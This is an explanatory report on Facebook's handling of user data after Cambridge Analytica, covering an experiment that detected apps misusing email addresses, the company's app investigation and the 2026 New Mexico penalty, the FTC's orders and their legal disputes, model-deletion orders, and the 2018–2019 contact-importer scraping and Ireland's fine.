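Giving each app its own address was slow, so the researchers also tried a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns, with one app in each cell. They used one Facebook account to give all the apps in a row the same address, and a second account to do the same for each column. If the same sender later wrote to the addresses for row 5 and column 12, the app in that cell was the likely source. The grid covered 1,024 apps with 64 addresses. Covering *N* apps takes about 2√*N* addresses, so 2,000 would be enough for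 a million apps.

This saving makes the method miss more apps, because the researchers can identify an app only if mail from the same sender reaches both of its addresses. If each address has a probability *ε* of receiving nothing, they miss the app with probability 1 − (1 − *ε*)², which is 19% when *ε* is 10%. In practice, the grid caught 9 of the 16 apps that the simpler method had caught and did not wrongly flag any others.

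The 16 apps whose addresses received mail from other senders did not all misuse data. Software first compared each sender with the name and web address of the app, and flagged 422 of the 12,704 emails. The researchers read all of these and found that 69 came from the apps after all. That left 353:

- 198 came from partners providing part of the service, such as a login system, which Facebook's rules allowed. They involved four apps.
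- 79 had nothing to do with the service and involved nine apps. In five of these cases the sender was a disclosed partner or owner.
- 76 were spam or scams, and involved three apps.

The researchers considered six apps, about 0.6% of the sample, to be clear or severe cases: the three linked to spam and scams, and three linked to unrelated mail from unknown senders that no privacy policy had mentioned. They also set up an account to catch any mail sent to nonexistent addresses on their server. It received no spam, so spammers are unlikely to have guessed the planted addresses.

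The 0.6% rate is probably an underestimate. When the researchers checked 100 of their installations, 7 had failed, 6 had led to an error on the website, and 31 had stopped at a registration form that their software did not complete. They could be confident that the app had received the address in only about 56. Some apps may also have needed more than the fifteen minutes before removal to collect the address. Spammers may have ignored the addresses because they belonged to an unknown domain instead of a familiar provider such as Gmail.

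The method also misses any misuse that doesn't end in an email or a targeted advertisement. For example, the researchers would not detect a company that bought a list of addresses and used it to link people's records from different sources. They considered querying data brokers to detect this, but most brokers did not give researchers access to their systems.

The experiment found misuse of data that the 2018 restrictions did not cover, so it does not show that the restrictions failed. Facebook had deliberately left the email address open, since a login button is of little use to a shop that cannot contact its customers. The experiment also found that 62 of the 1,024 apps had no privacy policy, although Facebook's terms required one. Facebook was relying on its written rules for these apps, and it was not enforcing this rule very well.

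### Did misuse fall?

We cannot tell from the experiment whether total misuse of Facebook data fell after 2018. Farooqi and colleagues ran it once, eight months after the April changes. They wrote that earlier research had no systematic way to detect misuse of data that apps had already received, so they had no comparable figure from before the changes. They suggested repeating the experiment on a larger scale over a longer period, which could at least show a trend in the misuse of email addresses.

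The effect on the data that Facebook withdrew would be much harder to measure. Farooqi and colleagues considered planting details such as a date of birth or a location, but had no reliable way to observe what happened to those details afterwards. So the restrictions may well have prevented a good deal of misuse that outsiders could not have detected.

Facebook's server logs could show how many people's records apps collected each month before and after April 2018. That would still not answer the broader question, because some companies that lost API access may have turned to scraping or bought similar data elsewhere, and the API logs would not record that activity.

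Developers could go on misusing data they had saved before April 2018, which also complicates any measurement. To address the oldest of this data, Facebook separately promised in the same March post to investigate every app that had had access to large amounts of data before 2014.

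## Facebook's investigation of app developers and the New Mexico verdict

Facebook's promise to investigate older apps was its main attempt in 2018 to deal with copies of user data already held outside the platform. Facebook said it would carry out a "full audit" of any app with suspicious activity and ban developers who had misused personal information. It also said that if it removed an app for misusing data, it would tell everyone who had used that app. In September 2026 a jury in New Mexico found that the company had misled the public about this investigation, among other things, and a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion.

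### How the investigation worked

Facebook hired a law firm, Gibson Dunn, to run its App Developer Investigation. The highest court in Massachusetts described the investigation in *Attorney General v. Facebook, Inc.* (2021), and Archibong gave a shorter account in *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation* (2019).

Staff chose which apps to examine by how many users an app had and how much data it could get, and later also by signs that it might break the rules. If an app worried them, investigators looked into the developer's background and analysed the app's activity on Facebook. They then contacted the developer with questions, which could lead to interviews, an inspection or a ban.

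Suppose a horoscope app had two million users in 2012. If Facebook had kept the logs, it might have found that the app requested the likes of its users' friends, far more data than a horoscope needs. But Facebook could not tell from the logs whether the developer later sold the likes to a marketing company, because that would have happened on other people's computers. It would have had to ask the developer, which by 2018 might have gone out of business or stopped checking its registered email address.

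Judge Francis Mathew, who set the New Mexico penalty, found that Facebook knew when it made its promises that it could not investigate as thoroughly as it promised or enforce deletion. He blamed this largely on the company's poor records and its failure to vet developers before giving them data (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*).

### The 69,000 suspended apps

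In May 2018 Facebook said it had examined thousands of apps and suspended about 200. By August it had suspended more than 400. In September 2019 Archibong wrote that the investigation had "addressed" millions of apps and that Facebook had suspended tens of thousands, which belonged to about 400 developers. Court filings unsealed in Boston at the same time put the number of suspended apps at 69,000.

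Facebook had suspended most of the 69,000 apps because their developers did not cooperate with the investigation. It had flagged about 10,000 for possible misuse of personal data. The filings did not show how many of those had misused data, and Archibong wrote that Facebook had not confirmed any cases of misuse beyond those it had already made public.

The total is also a poor measure of wrongdoing because many of the suspended apps, as Archibong explained, were tests that had never reached the public. The suspensions average more than 170 apps per developer, and few companies run that many real products. But a developer's silence doesn't show that its data was safe. Suspension stops an app from requesting more data, which matters little to a developer who has abandoned the app and kept the files.

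Facebook learned more when it pressed individual developers, though they did not always answer. In August 2018 it banned myPersonality, a quiz app from Cambridge researchers, because they would not agree to an audit and had shared data with only limited protection. Facebook said it would notify about four million people. New Scientist had reported that May that a working password for the app's data had been on a public website for about four years, which Facebook could not have seen in its own logs. In 2019 Facebook sued Rankwave, a South Korean data company, for failing to cooperate with its checks. Facebook could enforce its contract against a developer that refused only by going to court, and it could hardly have done that for tens of thousands of apps.

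### Massachusetts asks for the records

Massachusetts attorney general Maura Healey began investigating Facebook in March 2018 and demanded records from the company's own investigation of app developers, including the names of the apps and developers it had found suspicious. Facebook withheld much of this, arguing that the records were confidential because lawyers had directed the work in expectation of lawsuits. Healey took the company to court in 2019, and in January 2020 a judge ordered it to hand over most of what she wanted.

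Facebook appealed, and the state's highest court ruled in March 2021. The court agreed that Facebook had carried out the investigation because it expected litigation, rather than as routine policing of apps. But it also found that facts do not become secret because a lawyer collected them, and that Healey had shown a substantial need for the factual material. It sent the case back to the lower court to separate the facts from the lawyers' opinions.

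Facebook's position can reasonably be defended, because a company may investigate itself less frankly if it expects to hand the results to a prosecutor. But Facebook had announced this investigation to reassure its users, who had no way to check it. Three years later, a public authority with legal power to demand documents was still in court over which ones it could see.

### The case in Santa Fe

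New Mexico sued in 2021 under its Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. The trial began in Santa Fe on 8 September 2026 and lasted a little over two weeks. It covered what Facebook and its executives had told the public about users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of the platform's rules, and the investigation promised after Cambridge Analytica.

Jurors watched recorded testimony from Zuckerberg and former Facebook chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* that the state's lawyer questioned Zuckerberg mostly about content moderation and asked Sandberg about privacy and the app investigation.

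A former employee told the jury that executives' anger over the cost and pressure to finish had weakened the investigation, according to Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*. Law360's *Facebook Third-Party Apps Took User Data, Jury Told* reported that a technology expert called by the state said developers had "rampantly" farmed user data and that Facebook had closed investigations of dubious developers without acting.

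Facebook's lawyer, Dane Butswinkas, replied that the company had investigated suspicious apps and greatly improved its safeguards since the state sued. He said the state could point to just two breaches after five years of looking. *Facebook accused of deceiving users in New Mexico* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that in his closing argument he also asked jurors how many Cambridge Analyticas the trial had turned up, and answered that there was one.

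This was a fair point against a state that had had years to gather evidence, but it is weaker as evidence that misuse was rare. Other cases were most likely to turn up in Facebook's own investigation, which would have missed many of them if the company's records were as poor as the judge later found.

On 25 September the jury found 26 of the 29 statements wilfully deceptive, including nine about the response to Cambridge Analytica. The jury also sided with the state on all five questions about unconscionable practices, one for each subject. Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*, explains that such practices take advantage of people's lack of knowledge to a grossly unfair degree.

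### How jurors reached 43,899,720 violations

The jury counted one violation for each person in a statement's potential audience. It used two audience sizes, depending on where the statement had appeared.

| Where the statement appeared | Deceptive statements | Violations for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major news outlets | 11 | 2,100,000 | 23,100,000 |
| Facebook's own channels, such as its newsroom, executives' posts and earnings calls | 15 | 1,386,648 | 20,799,720 |
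| Both | 26 | | 43,899,720 |

The larger audience was roughly the population of New Mexico, and the smaller was an estimate of its Facebook users in 2020. The state did not have to identify anyone who had read a statement, so a New Mexican who used Facebook was counted 26 times, and one who had never opened an account was counted 11 times.

The statements about Cambridge Analytica accounted for more than 18.1 million violations, about 41% of the total. That count matches eight statements in the news and one on Facebook's own channels. The rest of the verdict concerned other subjects, including hate speech and misinformation, so the $25 billion was not solely a penalty for mishandling data. If the judge had divided it evenly among the violations, the nine statements would account for about $10 billion.

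### From $219 billion to $25 billion

The law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, and the judge decides the amount. At a hearing on 1 October the state asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if the penalty affected its share price. Meta argued for $345 million to $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*.

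On 21 October Judge Mathew ruled that the violations justified the maximum penalty of $5,000 each. For 43,899,720 violations, the total is $219,498,600,000, which *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (The Dispute Index, 2026) gives as the figure in his judgment. Some reports give 43,899,725 violations, which includes the five unconscionable practices. The judge then reduced the penalty to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. This is five times the $5 billion that the FTC fined Facebook in 2019.

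In explaining the high penalty, the judge discussed the app investigation at length and called it "willfully ineffective". According to Smalley, he attributed this to pressure from senior leaders to keep costs down, weak enforcement, poor investigative techniques and a wish to avoid setting a precedent for later investigations. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the judge also found Facebook had notified users about only two apps out of thousands. These were presumably Kogan's quiz and myPersonality.

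The judge found that apps tied to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. This is the closest figure in the case to a measure of the problem, and it is much larger than the roughly 350,000 people whom the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, thought Cambridge Analytica's data might have covered. But it doesn't show how many of them had their data sold or otherwise misused, or what the developers did with it. The jury did not have to decide those questions, because its verdict concerned whether Facebook's statements were deceptive, and they could have been deceptive even if most developers had behaved well.

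### Meta's appeal

On the day of the order, Meta told ABC News that it would appeal (*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*, 2026). Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the lawsuit an attempt "to impose a tax on speech" and said the company was confident of winning. Torrez thought an appeal could take three or four years.

Meta objects to the way the jury counted. It argues that the state never showed that anyone in New Mexico had seen the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. It says the law does not protect people who weren't using Facebook at the time, according to the Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). It also argues that a penalty of this size would violate constitutional protections for due process and against excessive fines.

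Legal experts interviewed by Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* thought the penalty was vulnerable. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, said its weakest point was the lack of proof that particular people had seen the statements. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University objected to "duplicative counting" and asked how many times one company could dupe the same person. Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law said the size alone would not necessarily invalidate the penalty, because state law allows a penalty for each wilful violation.

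These objections would have very different effects. The following table applies the $5,000 maximum to several ways of counting.

| What counts as a violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each statement, for everyone in its audience, as the jury counted | 43,899,720 | $219.5 billion |
| Each statement, for Facebook users only | 36,052,848 | $180.3 billion |
| Each resident, once | 2,100,000 | $10.5 billion |
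| Each Facebook user, once | 1,386,648 | $6.9 billion |
| Each statement, once | 26 | $130,000 |

Excluding people who did not use Facebook would make little difference, because the maximum would still be about seven times the $25 billion the judge ordered. Goldman's objection matters far more. If a court counted only one deception per person, the $25 billion would exceed the legal maximum even if the whole population were included. Requiring proof of who saw each statement could lower the maximum much further, because there is probably no record of who in New Mexico read a particular newspaper interview in 2018.

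### A large penalty, eight years late

The judgment came eight and a half years after Facebook promised the investigation and more than five years after New Mexico sued. By then, developers had had more than a decade to copy, sell or lose the data they collected before 2014, and the money will not recover any of it. Under the state constitution, penalties like this one go to education. Individual users receive nothing from the verdict, although they can still bring their own claims.

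The delay also weakens the penalty as a deterrent. In 2018, a more thorough investigation would have cost Facebook money immediately, while any penalty for a poor one was distant and uncertain. Most states later settled for comparatively little. In August 2026, Meta paid about $459 million to resolve the Cambridge Analytica claims of 46 states and two territories, an average of less than $10 million each, as part of a much larger settlement over child safety. An executive in 2018 who expected similar settlements with every state would have had little financial reason to spend more on auditing developers.

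A large award can still influence other companies. Even if the appeal reduced it to $3.45 billion, the top of the range Meta proposed, New Mexico alone would receive more than seven times what those 48 governments received combined. Interest of 15% a year gives Meta some reason not to prolong the case. If it lost after four years with the penalty intact, it would owe about $15 billion more. Meta's shares were up 2% after the announcement, so investors did not seem alarmed. They may have expected the penalty to shrink on appeal, or been thinking about the quarterly results due that afternoon.

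New Mexico won by showing that Facebook had deceived the public, so other companies could reduce their risk by keeping their promises or, as the state may not have intended, by making fewer of them. A platform that suspended a few apps without announcing an investigation would have given a jury much less to consider, but its users' data would be no safer. Deception law protects users' data best when a company wants to advertise its safeguards, because the company then has to make sure they exist.

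An order governing Meta's conduct could do more than a penalty for past statements. New Mexico has asked for an independent monitor, who might be able to check the company's practices without waiting for another scandal. Judge Mathew postponed a decision on that request when he set the penalty, and asked both sides for more written arguments.

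## The US Federal Trade Commission's orders against Facebook

New Mexico wants an independent monitor to check Meta's conduct. The FTC first required outside assessments of Facebook in 2012, two years before Kogan collected his data. It replaced that order with a far more detailed one in 2020 and has been trying to tighten the rules again since 2023. These orders are a fairly direct test of enforced data governance because the same company has faced written rules, outside checks and the threat of penalties for fourteen years.

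### The 2012 order

In 2011 the FTC filed a complaint accusing Facebook of deceiving its users. Rohit Chopra, a commissioner who voted against the 2019 settlement, summarised the charges in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019). The complaint alleged that Facebook had made some users' private friend lists public without asking them. It also alleged that Facebook had said apps received only the data they needed, when they could get nearly all of a user's data.

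Facebook settled, and the order took effect the next year. It barred the company from misrepresenting how it protected data or what it shared with apps. Facebook had to get a user's express consent before sharing data more widely than the user's privacy settings allowed. It also had to run a privacy programme that an outside assessor would examine every two years. The FTC imposed no fine, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first privacy violation of this kind. It can seek penalties from a company that breaks an order, and by 2019 these could reach $42,530 per violation.

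Under the order, Facebook could still use the friends permission to give apps data about a user's friends if it told those friends the truth and respected their settings. The FTC (2019) later alleged that Facebook had not told them the truth. In May 2012 Facebook added a warning to its main privacy page that friends' apps could receive a user's data, but removed it about four months after the order became final. Two later privacy tools, Privacy Shortcuts and Privacy Checkup, did not mention this sharing either.

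Full compliance with these rules might not have stopped Kogan, because a clear warning would probably have led only some people to change the default setting. A privacy programme that vetted developers would have been more likely to stop him. The FTC alleged that Facebook also violated the order by generally not screening developers before giving them data.

Outside checks did little to prevent the alleged violations, which took place while PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting firm Facebook had hired as its assessor, was evaluating the company. Chopra thought that firms paid by the company they review often lack independence. The order also did not require Facebook to report a developer's misuse of data. Facebook knew in December 2015 that Kogan had passed data to Cambridge Analytica, but the FTC did not open its investigation until March 2018, after the newspaper reports.

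### What the 2020 order added

Facebook agreed to new terms in July 2019, and the FTC issued them as an order in April 2020, after a judge approved the settlement. The $5 billion penalty was almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere, by the FTC's count. It equaled about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) sets detailed rules for developers. For example, a company that prints photo albums must certify to Facebook once a year that it follows the platform's terms, and state what it uses each type of data for, such as photos for printing and email addresses for receipts. If it also collects birthdays but cannot certify a proper use for them, Facebook must stop providing them. If it sends no certificate, Facebook must cut off its access to all data after a grace period of at most 30 days.

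Certificates alone would be weak protection, since Kogan and Nix had signed them. Facebook must therefore also monitor developers through manual reviews and automated scans, and carry out audits or other tests at least once a year. But the order does not set how many developers Facebook must audit, or require anyone to inspect their servers.

When a developer breaks the terms, Facebook may consider only how serious the violation was, the developer's malice or past violations, and the law. It may not consider the developer's revenue. The government had alleged that Facebook was more lenient with developers who made it money.

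Facebook must also tell the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of confirming that a developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, and must then send updates every 30 days until it has dealt with the problem. Under this rule, Facebook would have had to report Kogan's transfer by January 2016, more than two years before the FTC began investigating.

The reporting rule has weaknesses, though. The 30 days start only when Facebook confirms the misuse, so Facebook has nothing to report if it does not look for misuse. The rule also covers only outsiders' violations of Facebook's terms. Developers arguably violated no terms when Facebook's own server kept sending data to apps that people had stopped using.

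The outside assessments continue for 20 years. Facebook chooses the assessor, with the FTC's approval. The assessor must identify the evidence behind each finding, cannot rely mainly on what Facebook's managers say, and must give the FTC its documents on request. Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies, and he faces civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

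The order does less to limit Facebook's own use of data. Before launching or changing a product, Facebook must review the privacy risks and record its decision. For riskier products, it must also record any safer alternatives it knew of and why it did not adopt them. But the order prohibits few uses outright. One is advertising based on phone numbers that people provided to secure their accounts.

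The order's deletion deadlines apply to data on Facebook's own servers. Within 30 days of a user deleting information, Facebook must ensure that third parties can no longer get it from those servers, and it must normally erase the information or disconnect it from the user's account within 120 days. The order sets no similar deadline for developers' copies, which it covers only indirectly, by requiring Facebook to enforce its own terms.

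### Exceptions for portability and for friends

The developer rules do not apply to a company that receives data because a user chose to move it through a data portability protocol or standard. If a user transfers her photos from Facebook to a rival service this way, the rival does not have to certify anything, and Facebook does not have to monitor it or report what it does with the photos. Without this exception, Facebook could use its duty to police recipients as an excuse to obstruct people who want to leave. But the rival may be no more careful than an app developer, and the photos may show other people. The order does not define a portability protocol, so a court might have to decide how far the exception extends.

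Another exception concerns consent. If Ann can see Ben's photos on Facebook and shares them with an app, Facebook does not need Ben's express consent, provided the sharing does not materially exceed his privacy settings. Without some exception like this, Ann could not use an app to print pictures of a party unless Facebook asked everyone who had posted one.

But the friends permission worked in much the same way. Whether this exception would have covered Kogan's app depends on which of Ben's settings counts. If he had limited his posts to friends, giving them to an app seems to exceed that limit. But he also had an "Apps others use" setting, which allowed the sharing by default. The 2020 order forbids Facebook from misleading Ben about either setting, but the company could still bring back a friends permission if the new version went through a privacy review, so the 2015 closure remains Facebook's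 own decision.

### The dissents and the majority's reply

The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Common Dreams (2019) reported that the three Republicans voted for it and the two Democrats, Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, against.

Chopra objected mainly that the order did not change Facebook's business model. The company made money by collecting data to target advertising, and he thought this had led to the violations. Under the settlement, Facebook could still decide how much data to collect and what to do with it, "as long as it creates a paper trail".

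He also thought the penalty was too low. The majority had not published an estimate of what Facebook gained from its violations, while in 2012 the FTC had made Google pay more than five times its unjust gains. At the legal maximum per violation, $5 billion covers about 118,000 violations, and Facebook had more than 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada. However, a court would not necessarily have counted each user as a violation or imposed the maximum.

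According to wording quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2019), the settlement also resolved all consumer protection claims against Facebook, its officers and its directors that the FTC had known about before 12 June 2019. Chopra objected that the public could not tell which violations this covered, and that the majority had cited no documents or testimony to justify protecting the executives.

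Slaughter would have preferred to take Facebook to court. MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine* summarised her warning that the settlement would not restrict how Facebook collected or used people's data. It also noted that Facebook's share price had risen when news of the fine leaked.

Christine Wilson, one of the three commissioners in the majority, defended the settlement in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2019). She said that the FTC had no legal power to remove Zuckerberg and that the terms had to relate to the violations in the complaint, but that the order ended his ability to decide alone how Facebook handled privacy. She compared the order's reviews and certificates to speed bumps. Wilson shared some of the concerns about data collection, but thought Congress should decide what data companies may collect and how they may make money from it. She recalled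 that courts and Congress had rebuked the FTC before for overstepping its authority, and she asked Congress for a general privacy law and the power to fine companies for first violations.

Wilson was right that an order against one company is a poor way to write rules for a whole industry. Her argument is less persuasive as a reason for leaving Facebook's own use of data almost untouched, since the complaint covered Facebook's use of phone numbers, provided for security, to target advertising. Chopra had also noted that the FTC could reopen its order and add limits on collecting and using data without first going to a federal court, which it tried to do in 2023.

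### What the first assessor found

Facebook chose Protiviti, a consulting firm, as its first assessor under the new order, and the FTC's staff approved the choice. Protiviti examined the privacy programme's first six months, from October 2020 to April 2021, and Facebook submitted the report that July. The FTC quotes Protiviti as writing that "key foundational elements" were in place but that "substantial additional work is required".

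In the public version, the FTC blacked out the number of gaps and weaknesses and most of their descriptions, but said that the worst problems and the "sheer number" of them created substantial risks. The assessor had found faults in how Facebook assessed risks, managed third parties and handled data after users deleted it, among other areas. The FTC considered the third-party problems particularly significant because they involved the same areas that had led to its previous case.

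Six months is arguably too early to judge a programme of this size. Still, the assessor seems to have worked better than the one under the 2012 order, because it found serious faults and the FTC acted on them. But the FTC took 22 months to act, and people outside the company and the government cannot tell from the published text whether Facebook had a few bad controls or hundreds.

### The 2023 proposal and Meta's answer

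On 3 May 2023 the FTC issued an order to show cause, in which the agency tells a company how it wants to change an existing order and invites the company to object. Besides the faults in the privacy programme, the FTC cited the failure to cut off inactive apps and errors in Messenger Kids, a chat service for children under 13. Meta had promised that children could talk only to contacts their parents had approved, but between June 2018 and July 2019 coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with unapproved contacts.

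The FTC proposed much stronger limits on the company itself. Meta could use data from people under 18 only to provide its services and keep them secure. It could never use that data for advertising or to improve its algorithms, even after the person turned 18. Meta also could not launch any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no material gaps. It would also have had to report when it broke its own privacy commitments, a requirement that would have covered the inactive-app failure.

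All three commissioners then in office voted for the proposal. However, *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from "Monetizing" Minors' Data*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, notes that one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, questioned whether the limits on minors' data were closely enough connected to the earlier violations or orders. Wilson had raised a similar concern about the FTC's powers in 2019.

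After several extensions, Meta answered in April 2024, disputing the FTC's account of the facts. Meta had paid $5 billion to settle the case, and it argued that the agency could not change the terms three years later without Meta's agreement. In its slides for a hearing that November, Meta (2024) also argued that neither changed facts nor the public interest required reopening the case.

At the hearing, Bedoya asked Meta's lawyer, James Rouhandeh, about the agreement Facebook signed in 2011, which stated that the resulting order could be modified. Rouhandeh replied that the 2020 order had replaced the old one and no longer included this language, and that one had to assume the omission was intentional (FTC, 2024).

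The commissioners rejected this in January 2025. In the *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, they reasoned that the 2011 agreement was still in effect, and that the law allows the FTC to modify its orders whether or not the orders mention that power. Meta had also argued that the FTC was trying to enforce the order, which only a court could do. The commissioners answered that they were considering changes for the future and would not impose penalties for the past. They did not decide whether the facts justified the changes.

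### Who can change the order

The dispute over jurisdiction comes from how the parties wrote the settlement. In April 2020, Judge Timothy Kelly of the federal district court in Washington signed an order requiring Facebook to pay the $5 billion and consent to new FTC terms, set out in Attachment A. Four days later, the FTC issued those terms as its own order. If Attachment A belongs only to the FTC's order, the agency has a good argument that it can change the terms through its usual procedure. If it is also part of the court's order, Meta can argue that only the court can change them.

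In 2023, Meta asked Judge Kelly to halt the FTC's proceedings. He ruled that November that he had no jurisdiction because Attachment A was not part of his order. Meta then filed a separate lawsuit challenging the FTC's procedure under the Constitution. In March 2024, a different judge refused to halt the proceedings, and an appeals court also refused two weeks later. Fortune (2024) quoted the appeals court as saying that none of Meta's five constitutional arguments had "a likelihood of success".

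Meta had more success with its appeal against Kelly's ruling. In *United States v. Facebook, Inc.* (Randolph, 2025), the appeals court held that Attachment A was part of the court's order after all. The two documents were unclear, so the judges relied on Kelly's opinion approving the settlement, in which he had described the detailed obligations as part of his order and said that he kept the power to enforce them.

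The appeals court decided that Kelly had jurisdiction and sent the case back for him to consider Meta's other arguments. It did not bar the FTC from modifying the terms, although a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation interpreted the ruling that way.

Early in 2026 Meta asked Kelly again to block the FTC. MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data* quotes Meta's argument that the agency "may not modify a final judgment" of a federal court. The government replied in April that Meta had negotiated the settlement under a law that lets the FTC modify its own orders, with a court reviewing the changes afterwards (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer told the judge in November 2026 that his court had exclusive jurisdiction.

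No ruling had appeared by early December. The 2020 order remains in force, but none of the changes the FTC proposed in 2023, including protections for minors' data, has taken effect.

If Kelly rules for Meta, the government could still ask him to change the terms himself or to penalise violations. When he approved the settlement, he warned that further violations could bring a harsher penalty. If he rules for the FTC, the commissioners will still have to determine the facts and decide on the changes, and Meta could then appeal. Either way, the limits on minors' data are probably a long way off.

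The case shows how slowly an authority can strengthen an existing order, although Meta is entitled to contest rules it did not agree to, and the law was unclear enough that a district judge and an appeals court disagreed about it. Facebook cut apps' access far more quickly in 2018, but it had little reason to restrict its own use of teenagers' data, and nobody outside the company could have made it do so without a legal process.

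### Deleting models as well as data

The FTC announced cases against Cambridge Analytica, Nix and Kogan on the same day as the Facebook settlement. Nix and Kogan agreed to settle, and the FTC issued its final order against the company in December 2019. The FTC required all three to delete the Facebook data and any algorithms or equations derived even partly from it.

Deleting only the data would have left much of its value intact. Once trained, a personality model like Kogan's needs only a set of numbers for how much liking each page raises or lowers a score. Someone could erase every profile and still use those numbers to score new people.

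The 2020 order against Facebook had no general rule of this kind. Its closest provision covered face templates, the numerical patterns that Facebook used to recognise people in photos. Facebook had to delete certain users' templates within 90 days unless it gave those users clear notice and got their express consent. The order did not require Facebook to delete advertising systems that might have benefited from the practices in the complaint.

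The FTC has since ordered several other companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose photo storage app had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition technology. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with the pictures, as well as the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms based on data it had collected from children through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. Amazon's camera company, Ring, agreed to a similar requirement in 2023 for videos its staff had viewed unlawfully.

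The pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled later that year over a facial recognition system that had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. It had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. The requirement therefore extended beyond Rite Aid's own servers, although it still relied on the third parties to comply.

Model deletion can deter a company more than a modest fine, because it takes away the product that the company broke the law to build. It can also be disproportionate. If one photo in a thousand was used unlawfully, an order to destroy everything derived even partly from it could require the company to delete the whole model. The company might instead retrain the model without those photos, but this may be expensive and requires records that show which photos to leave out.

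### Checking that a model is gone

The main proof of deletion is usually the company's own statement. Everalbum, for example, had to give the FTC a written statement, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted its models. That is stronger proof than the certificate Nix signed for Facebook, because a false statement to the FTC can be a crime.

An inspector with full access could check training records to see which data went into which model, search backup logs for any copies engineers had saved, and question the engineers. If a company said it had destroyed its facial recognition model but was selling an equally accurate one a week later, the inspector would have good reason to look further. Statistical tests can also estimate whether a particular record was in a model's training data, but they are not always reliable, and running them requires already having the model.

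None of this can prove that no copy exists. A model can be small enough to email, and a company can train a new model on an old one's outputs without using the original data. The people in Kogan's files would have no way to know, because nobody can tell from a personality score alone how it was calculated.

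## Scraping of user profiles without an API

The FTC's 2020 order requires Facebook to oversee developers, who identify themselves, accept a contract and certify what they do with users' data, but scrapers do none of these things. In April 2021, someone posted the phone numbers and profile details of about 533 million Facebook users on a hacking forum. That was roughly six times as many people as in the Cambridge Analytica affair. Whoever collected the data had not needed API permissions or an access token.

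### From phone numbers to profiles

Scrapers collected Facebook profile data through the contact importer, a feature that helped users find friends by matching the phone numbers in their uploaded contacts to profiles. According to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, 2024), between January 2018 and September 2019 unknown people submitted random strings of digits instead of real contacts. Whenever a number matched a profile, they saved the two together.

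Each half of such a record was close to worthless alone, since a fraudster could learn nothing from a random phone number and a public profile gave no number. The importer linked the two. Snopes' *Was the Personal Info of a Half-Billion Facebook Users Leaked Online?* reports that the records contained names, Facebook IDs, locations, birthdates and some email addresses alongside the phone numbers, and that they included 32 million records on users in the United States and 11 million on users in the UK.

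Hiding a phone number did not help much. The man who brought the German case had made his number visible only to himself, but he had left a separate setting, which controlled who could find him by that number, at the default, "everyone". He could have limited it to friends or friends of friends, but he could not choose "only me" until May 2019.

Closing developer permissions had no effect on this scraping, because permissions limit what Facebook's API gives to other companies' apps, and the importer was part of Facebook's own app. *The Facts on News Reports About Facebook Data* (Clark, 2021), the company's public response, explained that the scrapers had used software that imitated the Facebook app. When Facebook switched off search by phone number in April 2018, it left the importer running, and the scraping continued for another 17 months. Facebook had a decent reason to keep the feature,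 which helped people find their friends, but less excuse for letting anyone check huge batches of numbers.

In September 2019 Facebook restricted the importer to prevent this, and Clark was confident that the change had closed this particular route. The records already taken still appeared on the forum 19 months later. Clark wrote that Facebook was trying to get the data set taken down but could not always stop such collections from recirculating.

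Clark also stressed, correctly, that the scrapers had not hacked Facebook's systems or obtained passwords or financial information. But a name and a working phone number are enough to send someone a convincing fraudulent text, and people seldom change their numbers. According to *Facebook-Datenleck* (2026), a guide for affected users from the German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, criminals have since used the data for phishing and identity theft. Facebook planned to tell users that scraping "happens regularly", according to internal documents reported in IAPP's *Documents highlight Facebook's plans to address future data-scraping incidents* (2021).

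### The Irish fine

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises Meta for the whole EU because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. The DPC opened an inquiry eleven days after the news broke. The inquiry covered Facebook's search and the contact importers in Messenger and Instagram from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, to September 2019.

In November 2022 the Data Protection Commission found that Meta had infringed Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires companies to build data protection into a system when they design it and while they run it. They must also set its defaults so that it uses only the data each purpose requires and does not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the user chooses that. The Commission's *Inquiry concerning Meta Dataset* (2022) records a reprimand, fines totalling €265 million and an order to make specified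 changes by a deadline. The other European authorities agreed with the decision.

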